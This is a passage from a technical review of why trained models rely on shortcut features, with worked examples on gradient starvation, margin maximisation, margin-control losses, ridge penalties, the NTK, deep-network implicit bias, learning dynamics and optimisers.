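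The reason is again the shared error. At the optimum, the weights are a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label and its error α_i = σ(−m_i) and divided by λ. Substituting them into the margins gives

m = (1/λ) U S² Uᵀ α.

If each example had its own feature, the errors would not affect each other. Because of the overlap, feature 1 also raises the margin of example 2. This lowers the error on example 2, and that error is the main source of the weight on feature 2.

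The paper illustrates this with a larger overlap, in which the entries of U are 0.8 and 0.6 and s₂ = 2. With λ = 1, raising s₁ from 2 to 6 increases the response to feature 1 from 1.46 to 3.62 and lowers the response to feature 2 from 0.21 to 0.16, so the ratio grows from 7:1 to 23:1.

The proof requires a small overlap, and the extension to many features is an informal argument. A more awkward limit is that features are defined as singular directions, which need not match any property a person would name. In the earlier example with x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y, the two properties always agree, so the decomposition finds a single direction that combines them. No feature counts as starved under this definition, even though x₂ lost four fifths of its weight.

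### Penalising scores instead of weights

The feature strengths enter the formula for the margins through S². They would cancel if the penalty were on ‖SVᵀθ‖² instead of ‖θ‖². This quantity is just the sum of the squared scores, because neither U nor the signs of the labels change the length of a vector. Since a squared score equals a squared margin, the new objective is

Σ log(1 + exp(−m_i)) + (λ/2) Σ m_i².

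*Gradient Starvation* calls this method spectral decoupling. If the model is flexible enough to set each score independently, each example's margin m_i satisfies σ(−m_i) = λm_i. This condition doesn't depend on the other examples or on feature strength, so all the margins end up equal. In the illustration above, the ratio between the two responses would stay at 7 to 1 however strong feature 1 became.

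Intuitively, a model can reduce the loss on an example either by relying more on a feature it has already learned or by learning another one. Relying more on the old feature also raises the scores of examples that the model already gets right, which increases the penalty.

Spectral decoupling does not change how a linear model divides its margin between features that agree on every training example. With x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y, the penalty determines only the total margin, 3w₁ + w₂, and gradient descent from zero weights still splits it 9 to 1 between x₁ and x₂.

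The paper's best-known test is to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured images. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that classified every digit correctly by shape would score 75%. Colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of training images, depending on the batch, but in only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. It was 67.1% and 68.7% with two methods that compare the training batches to find stable features.

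On images with the digits removed and only the colour left, the ordinary model and the decoupled one both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. The ordinary model answered these images with almost complete confidence, and the decoupled model with much less. Because the decoupled model used colour less confidently, the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

This is weaker evidence for starvation than it appears. Colour matches about 85% of the training labels and shape at most 75%, so the best possible classifier for the training data would follow colour whenever the two disagreed, and would score about 10% on the test. The training labels therefore explain most of the reliance on colour here. Spectral decoupling did well on the test by departing from that optimum, and its training accuracy was 70.0%, lower than colour alone would give. The researchers also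 tuned every method on the test data, as the paper acknowledges.

In a second task, which uses the CelebA celebrity photographs, the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Hair colour is visible in the photographs, so undertraining is a more plausible explanation here. But this version of the method pulled the scores towards chosen target values instead of zero, and the researchers picked its four settings for the best worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing the groups.

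The method also improved accuracy on images with small adversarial changes, from 30.1% to 67.7% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy on unaltered images did not fall. All of these networks trained outside the lazy regime, so their results support the method but don't test the theorem behind it.

### Geometric and statistical skew

A result that Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 partly explains why training would give a shortcut any weight when a core feature can classify every training example. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent on the logistic loss keeps increasing the weights indefinitely, but their proportions approach those of the maximum-margin classifier. Among the linear classifiers that give every example a margin of at least 1, this is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

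This happens because the error on an example with margin m shrinks roughly like exp(−m). As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins account for almost all the remaining error, so later training mostly raises those margins. A classifier trained without a weight penalty therefore ends up with the same preference for small weights that weight decay imposes explicitly.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) studied linear classifiers on tasks where the core feature always determines the label. They traced shortcut reliance to two properties of the data, which they called geometric and statistical skew.

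A small example shows geometric skew. Let the core feature always have the right sign but vary in size, with a smallest value of 0.2 across 1,000 training examples. A shortcut of size 1 agrees with the label in all but 20 of them. Among those 20, the smallest core value is 0.5, simply because a small group is less likely to include an extreme case. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 5 to give every example a margin of 1. With weight w on the core feature and b on the shortcut, the requirements are

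0.2w + b ≥ 1 for examples where the shortcut agrees with the label

0.5w − b ≥ 1 for examples where it does not.

The smallest weights that satisfy both are w = 2.86 and b = 0.43. The sum of squares falls from 25 to 8.3, so the maximum-margin classifier uses the shortcut. The shortcut helps on the large group, which contains the hardest examples and would otherwise require a large core weight.

Statistical skew can remain when the geometry gives the shortcut no advantage. Let both features have size 1, and let the shortcut match the label 90% of the time. The maximum-margin classifier now puts all its weight on the core feature, but gradient descent takes a very long time to get close to it. For large margins, the logistic loss is approximately exp(−m), and with small steps the weights change at the rates

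w′ = 0.9 exp(−(w + b)) + 0.1 exp(−(w − b))

b′ = 0.9 exp(−(w + b)) − 0.1 exp(−(w − b)).

Early in training, the 90% of examples where the shortcut works outweigh the other 10%, and b rises. It stops rising when the two terms balance, at b = ½ log 9 = 1.10, and stays there. The core weight w keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time. After 1,000 units of time, b is 17% of w, and after 1,000,000 it is 8%. Since training always ends after a finite time, the shortcut always keeps some weight.

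### A shortcut that outweighs a perfect core feature

A model can put some weight on a shortcut without much harm. In the geometric skew example, reversing the shortcut lowers the smallest margin from 1 to 0.14, but the model would still get every training example right. It would fail only on new examples with core values below 0.15. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, raise this objection to the earlier work, and also object that it concerned models with more weights than training examples. They looked for a worse failure in smaller models.

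In their data, the core feature equals the label exactly. The shortcut is ten times as large and matches the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The other 298 features are random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with no regularisation penalty. After 50,000 passes through the data, it classified every training example correctly, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy was below 40%. Accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% on the rest.

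The classifier had memorised the exceptions. In high dimensions, each example's noise is an almost unique pattern, so weights on the noise can correct one example with little effect on the others. Suppose there are 100,000 examples and 10,000 noise features, and the shortcut fails on 10 examples. With the core feature alone, giving every example a margin of 1 takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives nearly every example the same margin, with a sum of 0.01. The ten exceptions then have margins of −1, and using noise to move each one to +1 adds about 0.0004 to the sum. The total is 0.014, or roughly 0.02 after allowing for the noise weights' effect on other examples. By a bound that Puli and colleagues derive, a classifier that relies at least as much on the core feature as on the shortcut needs a sum of about 0.24.

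Their theorem generalises this. If there are few enough exceptions, enough noise features and a large enough shortcut, then with high probability the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature, and its accuracy on new exceptions is at most 50%. The result also covers models with fewer weights than training examples, where practitioners rarely worry about this kind of failure.

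However, the theorem's conditions are extremely demanding. One of its constants is more than five million, so for a model with fewer weights than examples, the theorem covers only shortcuts that fail in fewer than about one example in a hundred million. Constants in such proofs are often far larger than necessary, and the outcome it guarantees also occurred in an experiment where the shortcut failed in a tenth of the examples. But the guarantee does not apply to realistic datasets, so the evidence for those is the experiment and the reasoning behind the proof.

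Weight decay did not solve the problem. In a version with 800 features, the best penalty raised test accuracy only to about 50%. Smaller penalties made little difference, and larger ones did worse than no penalty, which Puli and colleagues attribute to the shortcut's larger size.

### Equal margins

A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature gives every example the same margin. One that uses the shortcut gives larger margins to examples where the shortcut matches the label and smaller margins to those where it does not. Maximum-margin training allows this difference because it only requires each margin to be at least 1.

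Puli and colleagues prove that in their data, if there are fewer features than examples, a linear classifier with equal margins on all training examples must use the core feature alone. Any weight on the shortcut makes the margins differ between examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and examples where it disagrees, and there are too few noise features to cancel this difference on every example. When there are more features than examples, many classifiers can have equal margins and the guarantee no longer holds.

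Puli and colleagues therefore propose margin-control losses, which fall as the margin grows up to some point and then rise again. One follows the logistic loss up to a margin of u and replaces any larger margin m with 2u − m, so that exceeding u is penalised as much as falling short of it by the same amount. Another adds λ log(1 + s²) to the loss, where s is the score. Spectral decoupling also belongs to this family, since it pulls all the margins towards one value. They argue that this effect on the margins explains its success better than gradient starvation does. Their data violate an assumption in the proof of the starvation theorem, yet spectral decoupling still gets a linear model to use the core feature.

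They tested four such losses on three tasks: classifying hair colour in CelebA, telling waterbirds from landbirds (where the background is the shortcut), and detecting toxic online comments (where mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut). The comparison methods, Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast, first train an ordinary model, use it to guess which examples the shortcut misleads, and then train a second model to correct for them. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy. The researchers chose the settings using group labels on held-out data for the first three columns, and without group labels for the last three.

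| Method | CelebA, with group labels | Birds, with | Comments, with | CelebA, without | Birds, without | Comments, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| Margin control (range of four losses) | 79.4–82.8 | 75.9–80.5 | 67.8–69.9 | 70.3–76.7 | 74.5–78.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

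The columns without group labels are more informative, because developers often don't know the shortcut in advance. In those columns, every margin-control loss beat every alternative on every task. Each figure averages only two runs, and some vary a lot between runs. For example, ordinary training on CelebA with group labels has a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

Changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA by more than 20 points. The best combination used large values of both. Puli and colleagues suggest that such settings make training unstable enough to keep the margins from growing, and so have an effect like margin control. If that is right, weight decay can reduce shortcut reliance in a deep network even though it failed to do so in their linear experiment.

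### Choosing the penalty in high-dimensional regression

The results so far concern classification, where shortcut reliance might come from the logistic loss and its preference for large margins. Bombari and Mondelli study linear regression with squared error and a ridge penalty in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025). To measure shortcut reliance, they keep an input's shortcut part, replace its core part with an unrelated one, and calculate how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label. This measure is zero for a model that ignores the shortcut.

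Their formula for this quantity depends on the strength of the penalty and the covariance of the data. The most important properties of the covariance are how closely the shortcut follows the core part and how simple the shortcut is. A shortcut is simple if a few directions account for most of its variation.

The earlier ridge example, with two standardised features whose correlation is 0.9 and a target equal to the first, shows how the penalty works. For a penalty of strength λ, the weight on the second feature is

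0.9λ / ((1 + λ)² − 0.81).

Shortcut reliance is zero without a penalty, rises to a maximum of 0.31 at λ = 0.44, and then falls as a larger penalty shrinks all the weights.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where shortcut reliance increases with the penalty. If someone tunes the penalty in the usual way, a slightly weaker one would therefore reduce reliance on the shortcut but also lower accuracy on ordinary data.

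The result extends to random-features models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training fits only the output weights. Such a model behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty whose strength depends partly on the size of the hidden layer. A large network can therefore act as if it had a weight penalty even when training includes none. The equivalence depends on the hidden layer staying fixed, so it does not cover networks that learn their features.

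### The dispute over the cause

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that margin maximisation cannot fully explain shortcut reliance. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes the score of another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of scores that training can adjust independently, and under squared error, each pattern's eigenvalue determines how fast training adjusts it. Lim and colleagues treat these patterns as the network's features.

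One analysis covers linear networks trained on data that form clusters, each with a centre and some random spread. Most examples belong to clusters where the shortcut holds. If the centres are at right angles, the eigenvalue of the feature that points to cluster k is v + π_k r_k², where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, r_k is the distance of its centre from the origin, and v is the average spread. Among clusters at the same distance, the features of larger clusters therefore have larger eigenvalues, and the network learns those features sooner.

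Learning something sooner does not by itself mean relying on it more in the end. But Lim and colleagues also derive the size of the weight on each feature after training has finished:

π_k r_k / (v + π_k r_k²).

In an example with four clusters at distance 1, two have 45% of the data each and two have 5% each. If the spread is 0.5, each large cluster gets a weight of 0.47 and each small one gets 0.09. If the spread is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. With no spread, the weights would be equal, so the imbalance that remains after training comes from cluster size and spread together.

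Spectral decoupling does not remove this imbalance. As its penalty becomes very strong, the proportions of the weights approach those that squared error gives. A strong penalty keeps the scores close to zero, where the logistic loss is nearly the straight line log 2 − m/2. Adding the penalty (λ/2)m² to this line gives a squared error around a small target margin of 1/(2λ). Training is then least squares with the same target margin for every example, which still favours the larger clusters. If training already used squared error, adding spectral decoupling does not change the proportions.

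The apparent contradiction with Puli and colleagues comes from different assumptions about the core feature. In their data, the core feature has no noise, so a classifier that uses it alone can give every example the same margin. In the clustered data, the examples are spread out and no linear classifier can equalise the margins. Least squares then reduces the errors on the large clusters by allowing larger errors on the small ones. When clusters overlap, the best possible classifier also favours the larger ones, so some of this imbalance is not a mistake.

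Lim and colleagues support the theory with a pretrained 18-layer network on the bird and CelebA images. They measured how closely labels lined up with the kernel's top eigenfunctions and found that labels based on the shortcut lined up better than the true labels. But they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so they were bound to find labels that the network had learned easily. They also acknowledge that when cluster centres lie at different distances, the eigenvalues may not show which feature has the most influence after training.

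Removing the weight penalty does not eliminate shortcut reliance, because the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues was trained without one and still relied on the shortcut. Gradient descent already tends towards small weights, and the solution under weight decay approaches the maximum-margin classifier as the penalty goes to zero. The weight penalty and margin maximisation are therefore versions of the same cause.

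Replacing cross-entropy with another loss can remove shortcut reliance if the core feature is clean, as the equal-margin theorem shows, but not in general. *Gradient Starvation* conjectures that models trained with squared error are more robust because they avoid starvation, but squared error still produces shortcut reliance in the regressions of Bombari and Mondelli and in the clustered data.

Changing the data can remove shortcut reliance without changing the loss or the training method. Puli and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ahuja and colleagues in which gradient descent on the same kind of loss learned only the perfect core feature. The main difference was that the data had no noise features, so the classifier could not easily memorise the exceptions.

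The theorems therefore best support the view that the training method and the dataset jointly cause shortcut reliance. Training is biased towards small weights, and in some datasets a shortcut lets the classifier fit most examples with smaller weights than the core feature would need. A loss that equalises margins can counter this when the core feature is clean and the training data include enough exceptions to the shortcut. When the core feature is noisy, as it usually is in human judgements of text, none of these losses is guaranteed to fix the problem, and developers need more examples in which the shortcut fails.

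## What changes in theory when the network is deep

In the linear models covered so far, the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas in a deep network it depends on products of weights from successive layers. Training still adjusts all the weights to reduce the same error, so a strong feature can still crowd out a weak one. But training may divide the margin between features very differently. A weak feature can end up with the same weight as in a linear model, or with none, depending on how the layers connect and how large the initial weights are.

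### Weight decay on layered weights

A two-layer version of the earlier example, where x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y, gives each feature its own path through the network. The first layer multiplies x_j by u_j and the second multiplies the result by v_j, so the feature's effective weight is w_j = u_j v_j. This network can represent exactly the same classifiers as the linear model, but weight decay now acts on u_j and v_j instead of w_j.

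Many pairs (u, v) give the same w, and the penalty favours the pair with the smallest sum of squares. Since (|u| − |v|)² is never negative,

(u² + v²)/2 ≥ |uv| = |w|,

with equality when |u| = |v|. Weight decay of strength 0.1 on both layers therefore amounts to a penalty of 0.1(|w₁| + |w₂|) on the effective weights. This is the L1 penalty, and its solution is the one calculated earlier: w₁ = 1.12 and w₂ = 0. The linear model with the same weight decay kept a weight of 0.34 on the weak feature.

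The weak feature disappears because the loss gradient on each layer's weight is proportional to the other layer's weight. If u₂ and v₂ both equal a, the loss pushes each up by σ(−m) · a and the penalty pulls each down by 0.1a. Early in training, the error σ(−m) is 0.5, so the weight on x₂ grows. Once x₁ has reduced the error to 0.033, the pull is three times the push, and the weight on x₂ decays to zero.

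With L layers, the sum of the squares of the L factors that multiply to give w is smallest when the factors are equal in size, and it is then L|w|^(2/L). *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves this for diagonal networks, in which each feature has its own path. For L above 2, this penalty rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so the first bit of weight on a new feature adds the most to it. The problem is then non-convex, so it can have several separate minima, and the starting weights can determine which one training reaches.

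In the example, three layers are enough to show this. The penalty on each feature is 0.15|w|^(2/3), and there are two useful minima. One uses only x₁, with a weight of 1.14 and a total penalised loss of 0.20. The other uses only x₂, with a weight of 2.54 and a loss of 0.36. The second is worse, but gradient descent cannot leave it. The error there is 0.073, so if x₁ has a weight of a in each layer, the loss pushes each of these weights up by 0.22a² and the penalty pulls it down by 0.1a. The weights therefore shrink unless a is above 0.45. If training starts with layer weights of 1 for x₂ and 0.1 for x₁, it ends with x₂ alone. If both start at 1, it ends with x₁ alone.

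The head start matters only with more than two layers. With two layers, x₁ would win from either start. A solution that used only x₂ would have an error of 0.1, so the push on the layer weights of x₁ would be 0.3a against a pull of 0.1a, and any non-zero weight would grow.

### When hidden units read several features

The penalty favours a single feature only because each feature has its own path. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit reads every input. Suppose one hidden unit computes a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ and the output multiplies this by c. The effective weights are w₁ = ca₁ and w₂ = ca₂, and the inequality used above now gives

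(a₁² + a₂² + c²)/2 ≥ |c| · √(a₁² + a₂²) = √(w₁² + w₂²).

Both features share the output weight c, so using the second one does not require a separate path to the output. More hidden units cannot lower the minimum penalty. That penalty depends only on the L2 length of (w₁, w₂), and the solution keeps the linear model's ratio of 3 to 1. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the weights are 1.03 and 0.34, almost the same as in the linear model.

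Gunasekar and colleagues show that this holds for a fully connected linear network with one output at any depth L. The penalty is L times the L2 length to the power 2/L, which changes how far the weights grow but not their direction. They also prove that, without a penalty, gradient descent approaches the same maximum-margin classifier as in a linear model if the loss goes to zero and the weights settle into a fixed direction. With several outputs, even a two-layer network has a different bias, towards a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which favours a few shared directions.

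Gunasekar and colleagues found that linear convolutional networks whose filters are as wide as the input have a different bias, towards classifiers that use few spatial frequencies. With two layers, the network minimises the sum of the absolute frequency weights. Consider a row of 100 pixels and two classifiers with the same L2 length, one that measures average brightness and one that reads a single pixel. Average brightness is a single frequency, while a single pixel involves all 100 equally, so the penalty on the pixel classifier is ten times as large. A brightness shortcut like the one in the altered cat and dog photographs would carry a small penalty in such a network. The network in that experiment was nonlinear, though, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

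*A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) treats these architectures in one framework. For networks with more than two layers, its classification theorem, like that of Gunasekar and colleagues, usually guarantees only a stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement. Better solutions may exist elsewhere, as with the classifier that used only x₂.

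### Two-layer ReLU networks

A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of these units can compute nonlinear functions. If a hidden unit has incoming weights a and outgoing weight c, the least penalty for its contribution is |c| times the length of a. Within one unit, the penalty is an L2 length, as in the fully connected linear network. But the penalties are summed across units, as in an L1 penalty, which favours solutions with few hidden units.

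In the two-feature example, leaving out constants, the best network has one unit for positive examples and one for negative examples. Each unit can use both features without extra output weight, so it weights them in the ratio 3 to 1, and x₂ gets no less relative weight than in the linear model. A feature is at a greater disadvantage if it needs its own hidden units. For example, a network needs at least two ReLU units to detect that a measurement is far from zero in either direction. If a simpler feature already classifies the examples, those two units add to the penalty but reduce the loss very little. The number of hidden units a feature needs is one way to make availability precise.

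Gradient descent can produce this preference without explicit weight decay. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, prove that when both layers of an infinitely wide network train on the logistic loss, the classifier approaches the maximum margin for this summed penalty. If only the output layer trains, the classifier instead approaches the maximum margin for an L2 penalty on fixed random features.

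The theorem assumes that training converges and that the starting units cover every direction. It also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. The version for ReLU needs assumptions that Chizat and Bach consider too strong. The theorem does not bound how long training takes.

They tested the prediction on networks with 1,000 ReLU units. The inputs had 15 dimensions, but only two determined the label. In those two dimensions, the data formed a three-by-three grid of clusters, each randomly assigned a class. Training both layers gave lower test error than training only the output layer. The preference for few units helped here because it led the network to ignore the 13 useless dimensions. The same preference would do harm if some of those dimensions carried weak but valid evidence about the label.

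### The lazy and feature-learning regimes

Results for infinitely long training poorly predict what a network learns when training stops at a modest margin. What it has learned by then also depends on the initial scale, the size of the weights when training starts. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a two-layer diagonal network in which this dependence has an exact formula. Each effective weight is a difference of squares, w_j = p_j² − q_j², and every p_j and q_j starts at α, so the effective weights start at zero whatever α is.

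The push on p_j is proportional to p_j itself. If α is large, a tiny relative change in p_j produces all the weight the classifier needs, so the push stays almost constant and the network trains like a linear model. This is the lazy regime, which the gradient starvation theorem assumes. If α is small, p_j has to grow many times over, and it does so exponentially. The path for x₁ has three times the growth rate, so the gap between it and the other path compounds. This is the feature-learning regime, which Woodworth and colleagues call "rich".

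They derived the formula for squared error, where among all the solutions that fit the data exactly, gradient descent picks one that minimises a penalty between L2 (large α) and L1 (small α). In the two-feature example, the path of the weights has the same form for the logistic loss:

w_1/w_2 = 3 + (w_2/α²)².

When α² is much larger than w₂, the ratio is 3 to 1, as in the linear model. The table shows the weights when training stops at a margin of 3.36, where the linear model also stopped.

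| Initial scale α | w₁ | w₂ | w₁/w₂ | Confidence with x₁ missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.34 | 3.0 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.33 | 3.1 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.046 | 24 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 1.12 | 0.0022 | about 500 | 0.50 |

Feature learning makes undertraining much worse here, even with no penalty on the weights. Adding a third layer makes it worse still, cutting w₂ from 0.046 to 0.020 if the product of each path's starting weights stays at 0.01, as in the row for α = 0.1. Woodworth and colleagues found that with two layers, α may have to be exponentially small to get close to the L1 solution, while with three or more it can be much larger.

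Under squared error, gradient descent without a penalty approaches the L1 solution at every depth as α goes to zero, whereas explicit weight decay on L layers gives the exponent 2/L. The two are therefore not always equivalent.

For classification, *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) shows that endless training reaches the feature-learning solution from any initial scale. This is consistent with the formula, because w₂ eventually outgrows α². But it can take too long to happen in practice. With α = 10, the ratio reaches 6 only at a margin of about 3,300, where the loss is so small that it rounds to zero in standard computer arithmetic. Even with α = 1, the ratio reaches 6 only at a margin of 33, where the loss is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. In one run with a very large initial scale, Chizat and Bach saw the classifier first approach the lazy solution and later the one with few hidden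 units.

A wide network can train in the lazy regime even when its initial output is close to zero, because many small contributions add up. An imbalance between the layers' starting weights also pushes training towards the lazy regime, according to *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021).

Practical networks seem to lie near the boundary between the lazy and feature-learning regimes. Woodworth and colleagues multiplied a standard random initialisation by α and trained networks on images until they classified every training example correctly. On handwritten digits, a network with 5,000 hidden units had a test error of about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more. With only the output layer trained, the error was 2.7%. In all their experiments, the standard setting, α = 1, gave good accuracy and was just short of the lazy regime. Error on ordinary test sets like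 these can fall even if the network drops valid features, so the results show the benefit of feature learning but not its effect on shortcuts.

### Which directions a network learns first

Depth also affects the order of learning. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for a linear network with one hidden layer, squared error and several outputs. They decomposed the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate directions, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs with strength s. If u is how much of a direction the network has learned, then with suitable starting weights

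τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because u is small, then fast, and then slow again as u approaches s. The time to get from u₀ to u is

t = (τ/2s) · log[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ].

With u₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1, a direction of strength 3 is half learned at t = 1.33, and a direction of strength 1 is half learned at t = 3.45. At t = 1.33, the weaker direction is only 1.4% learned. By t = 2.10, the stronger direction is 99% learned and the weaker one 6%, so stopping training then would leave the weaker direction mostly unlearned.

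Under the same assumptions, a model with no hidden layer would have learned half of each direction by t = 0.69. The inputs are assumed to be whitened (uncorrelated, with equal variance), so neither direction has an advantage in scale. The difference in timing comes entirely from the extra layer.

In this model, the network eventually learns every direction in full, because the directions account for different parts of the output and learning one doesn't change the error on the others. In the two-feature example, however, the features are redundant. Both predict the same label, and the correlations contain only one direction, in which x₁ and x₂ always appear in the ratio 3 to 1. A fully connected network learns them together and never learns x₂ on its own.

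Saxe and colleagues found that the formula also roughly matched a nonlinear network on one artificial task, though they expected the match to depend on the task.

### Learning one unit at a time

In many networks, the loss falls in steps with long plateaus between them. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) attributes the plateaus to saddle points, where the slope is zero but some direction still leads downhill. An optimal solution for a network with one hidden unit (a neuron, convolutional filter or attention head) is also a point of zero slope in a wider network, and usually a saddle. Training from small weights approaches the one-unit solution, slows down near it, and then moves on to a solution with two effective units.

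If one unit is enough to fit every example, squared error reaches zero at the first stage and training stops. The network never learns a feature that needs more units, even if that feature is equally predictive. With the logistic loss, some error always remains, but it may be too small to change this.

Zhang and colleagues identify two reasons why one unit's worth of structure grows before the rest. One, which applies to linear networks, is that strong directions in the data grow faster, as in Saxe and colleagues' model. If layer weights start around 0.001 and the two strongest directions have strengths 3 and 1, the weights along the weaker one are still around 0.01 when those along the stronger one reach ordinary size.

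In simplified attention layers, small differences in the random starting weights cause one head to get far ahead of another. The simplest version of the growth equation is dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If v starts at 0.010 in one head and 0.009 in another, the second has reached only 0.083 when the first reaches 1, so an initial difference of about 10% has grown to a factor of twelve.

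The two explanations make different predictions, and simulations on small networks confirmed them. Making all the strengths equal removed every plateau after the first in linear networks but only shortened the plateaus in attention networks. Adding units made little difference to linear networks but shortened the plateaus in attention networks, because random starting values lie closer together when there are more of them.

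Learning in stages is not universal. Networks with large random starting weights generally skip the stages, and so do linear networks with one output, because a single unit can already represent any solution. The analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists a proof for the whole course of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. Two results for ReLU networks cover part of this:

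- Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, analyse how deep ReLU networks leave the first saddle, at zero. Along the best escape route, the largest singular value in layer ℓ exceeds every other by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4), which is only 2 at layer 16.
- *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) describes the sequence of saddles for ReLU networks, but only for training inputs at right angles to each other.

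The evidence is weaker for language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, notes that researchers have not fully established the link between these dynamics and attention heads in realistic transformers. It also warns that a sudden drop in the loss can be the sum of gradual changes in many heads, so a step in the loss curve does not show that the network has just acquired a feature.

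"Simple" also has several meanings in this literature. For Zhang and colleagues, it means needing few units. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists other meanings that are not equivalent, such as varying slowly across inputs (low frequency) or being insensitive to small changes in the input. A feature can be simple in one sense and complex in another, so testing the claim that networks learn simple features first requires defining "simple."

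### Different networks, different sufficient features

A network may neglect a feature that is no weaker than the one it uses. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue that this is common in image data, which often have a "multi-view" structure, meaning that several features can each identify the class. In their thought experiment, 80% of training examples contain several such features, and the other 20% lack some of them.

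Suppose that cars have two such features, wheels and headlights, and that 10% of car pictures show only the wheels and 10% only the headlights. A network that has learned wheels can classify 90% of the pictures, all but those with only headlights. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022), which examines the hypothesis, explains that these are too few for the network to learn a new feature, so it memorises them. Its training accuracy is then perfect, but it can only guess on new pictures that show headlights without wheels.

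Another network with different random starting weights may learn headlights and memorise the pictures that show only wheels. If each feature is equally likely to be learned, the probability that ten networks all learn the same one is 0.2%, so averaging their outputs would almost always cover both features. This gives a reason why ensembles (groups of models whose outputs are averaged) work, beyond the cancelling of random errors. It also resembles feature bagging, except that the random starting weights, rather than a person, divide up the features.

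Allen-Zhu and Li report that ten separately trained copies of a 34-layer image network detected cars through different features. This supports the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn different features, although it doesn't show that each copy failed to learn the features the others used.

The training loss of a linear model with weight decay has only one minimum, so every run ends with the same weights, and two equally large and reliable features get equal weight. But in a deep network, testing one trained model may reveal little about which feature the next run will use, even with the same data and settings.

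A network can also learn features from other networks through knowledge distillation, in which a student model trains on the output probabilities of another model or an ensemble. Under the multi-view hypothesis, these probabilities contain traces of features that the student would not have learned from the labels alone. But if the ensemble as a whole relies on a shortcut, the student can learn that too.

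### Real data, optimisers and pretraining

Most of these theorems assume unusually clean data: inputs at right angles, whitened inputs, or classes that the model can separate perfectly. Human comparisons of text have none of these properties, because their labels are noisy and their features overlap.

Most of the theory also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Adam divides each weight's slope by a running estimate of its usual size. In the two-feature example, the slope for w₁ is always three times the slope for w₂. The division cancels this factor, so both weights grow equally, and each is 0.84 at a margin of 3.36. The contributions to the margin are in the ratio 3 to 1, instead of 9 to 1 under plain gradient descent, and confidence with x₁ missing is 0.70 instead of 0.58. The same cancellation happens on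 two-layer paths that start equal, where plain gradient descent from a small scale left x₂ with almost no weight.

This calculation has no noise, but in practice each step uses a small batch of examples. A feature that appears in few examples has an erratic slope, and Adam takes smaller steps on average when the slope is erratic, so rare features could still be crowded out. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (2026) cites work that treats AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, as optimisation under a limit on the largest weight. Such a limit does not favour dropping a weak feature, because adding a small weight does not raise the largest one.

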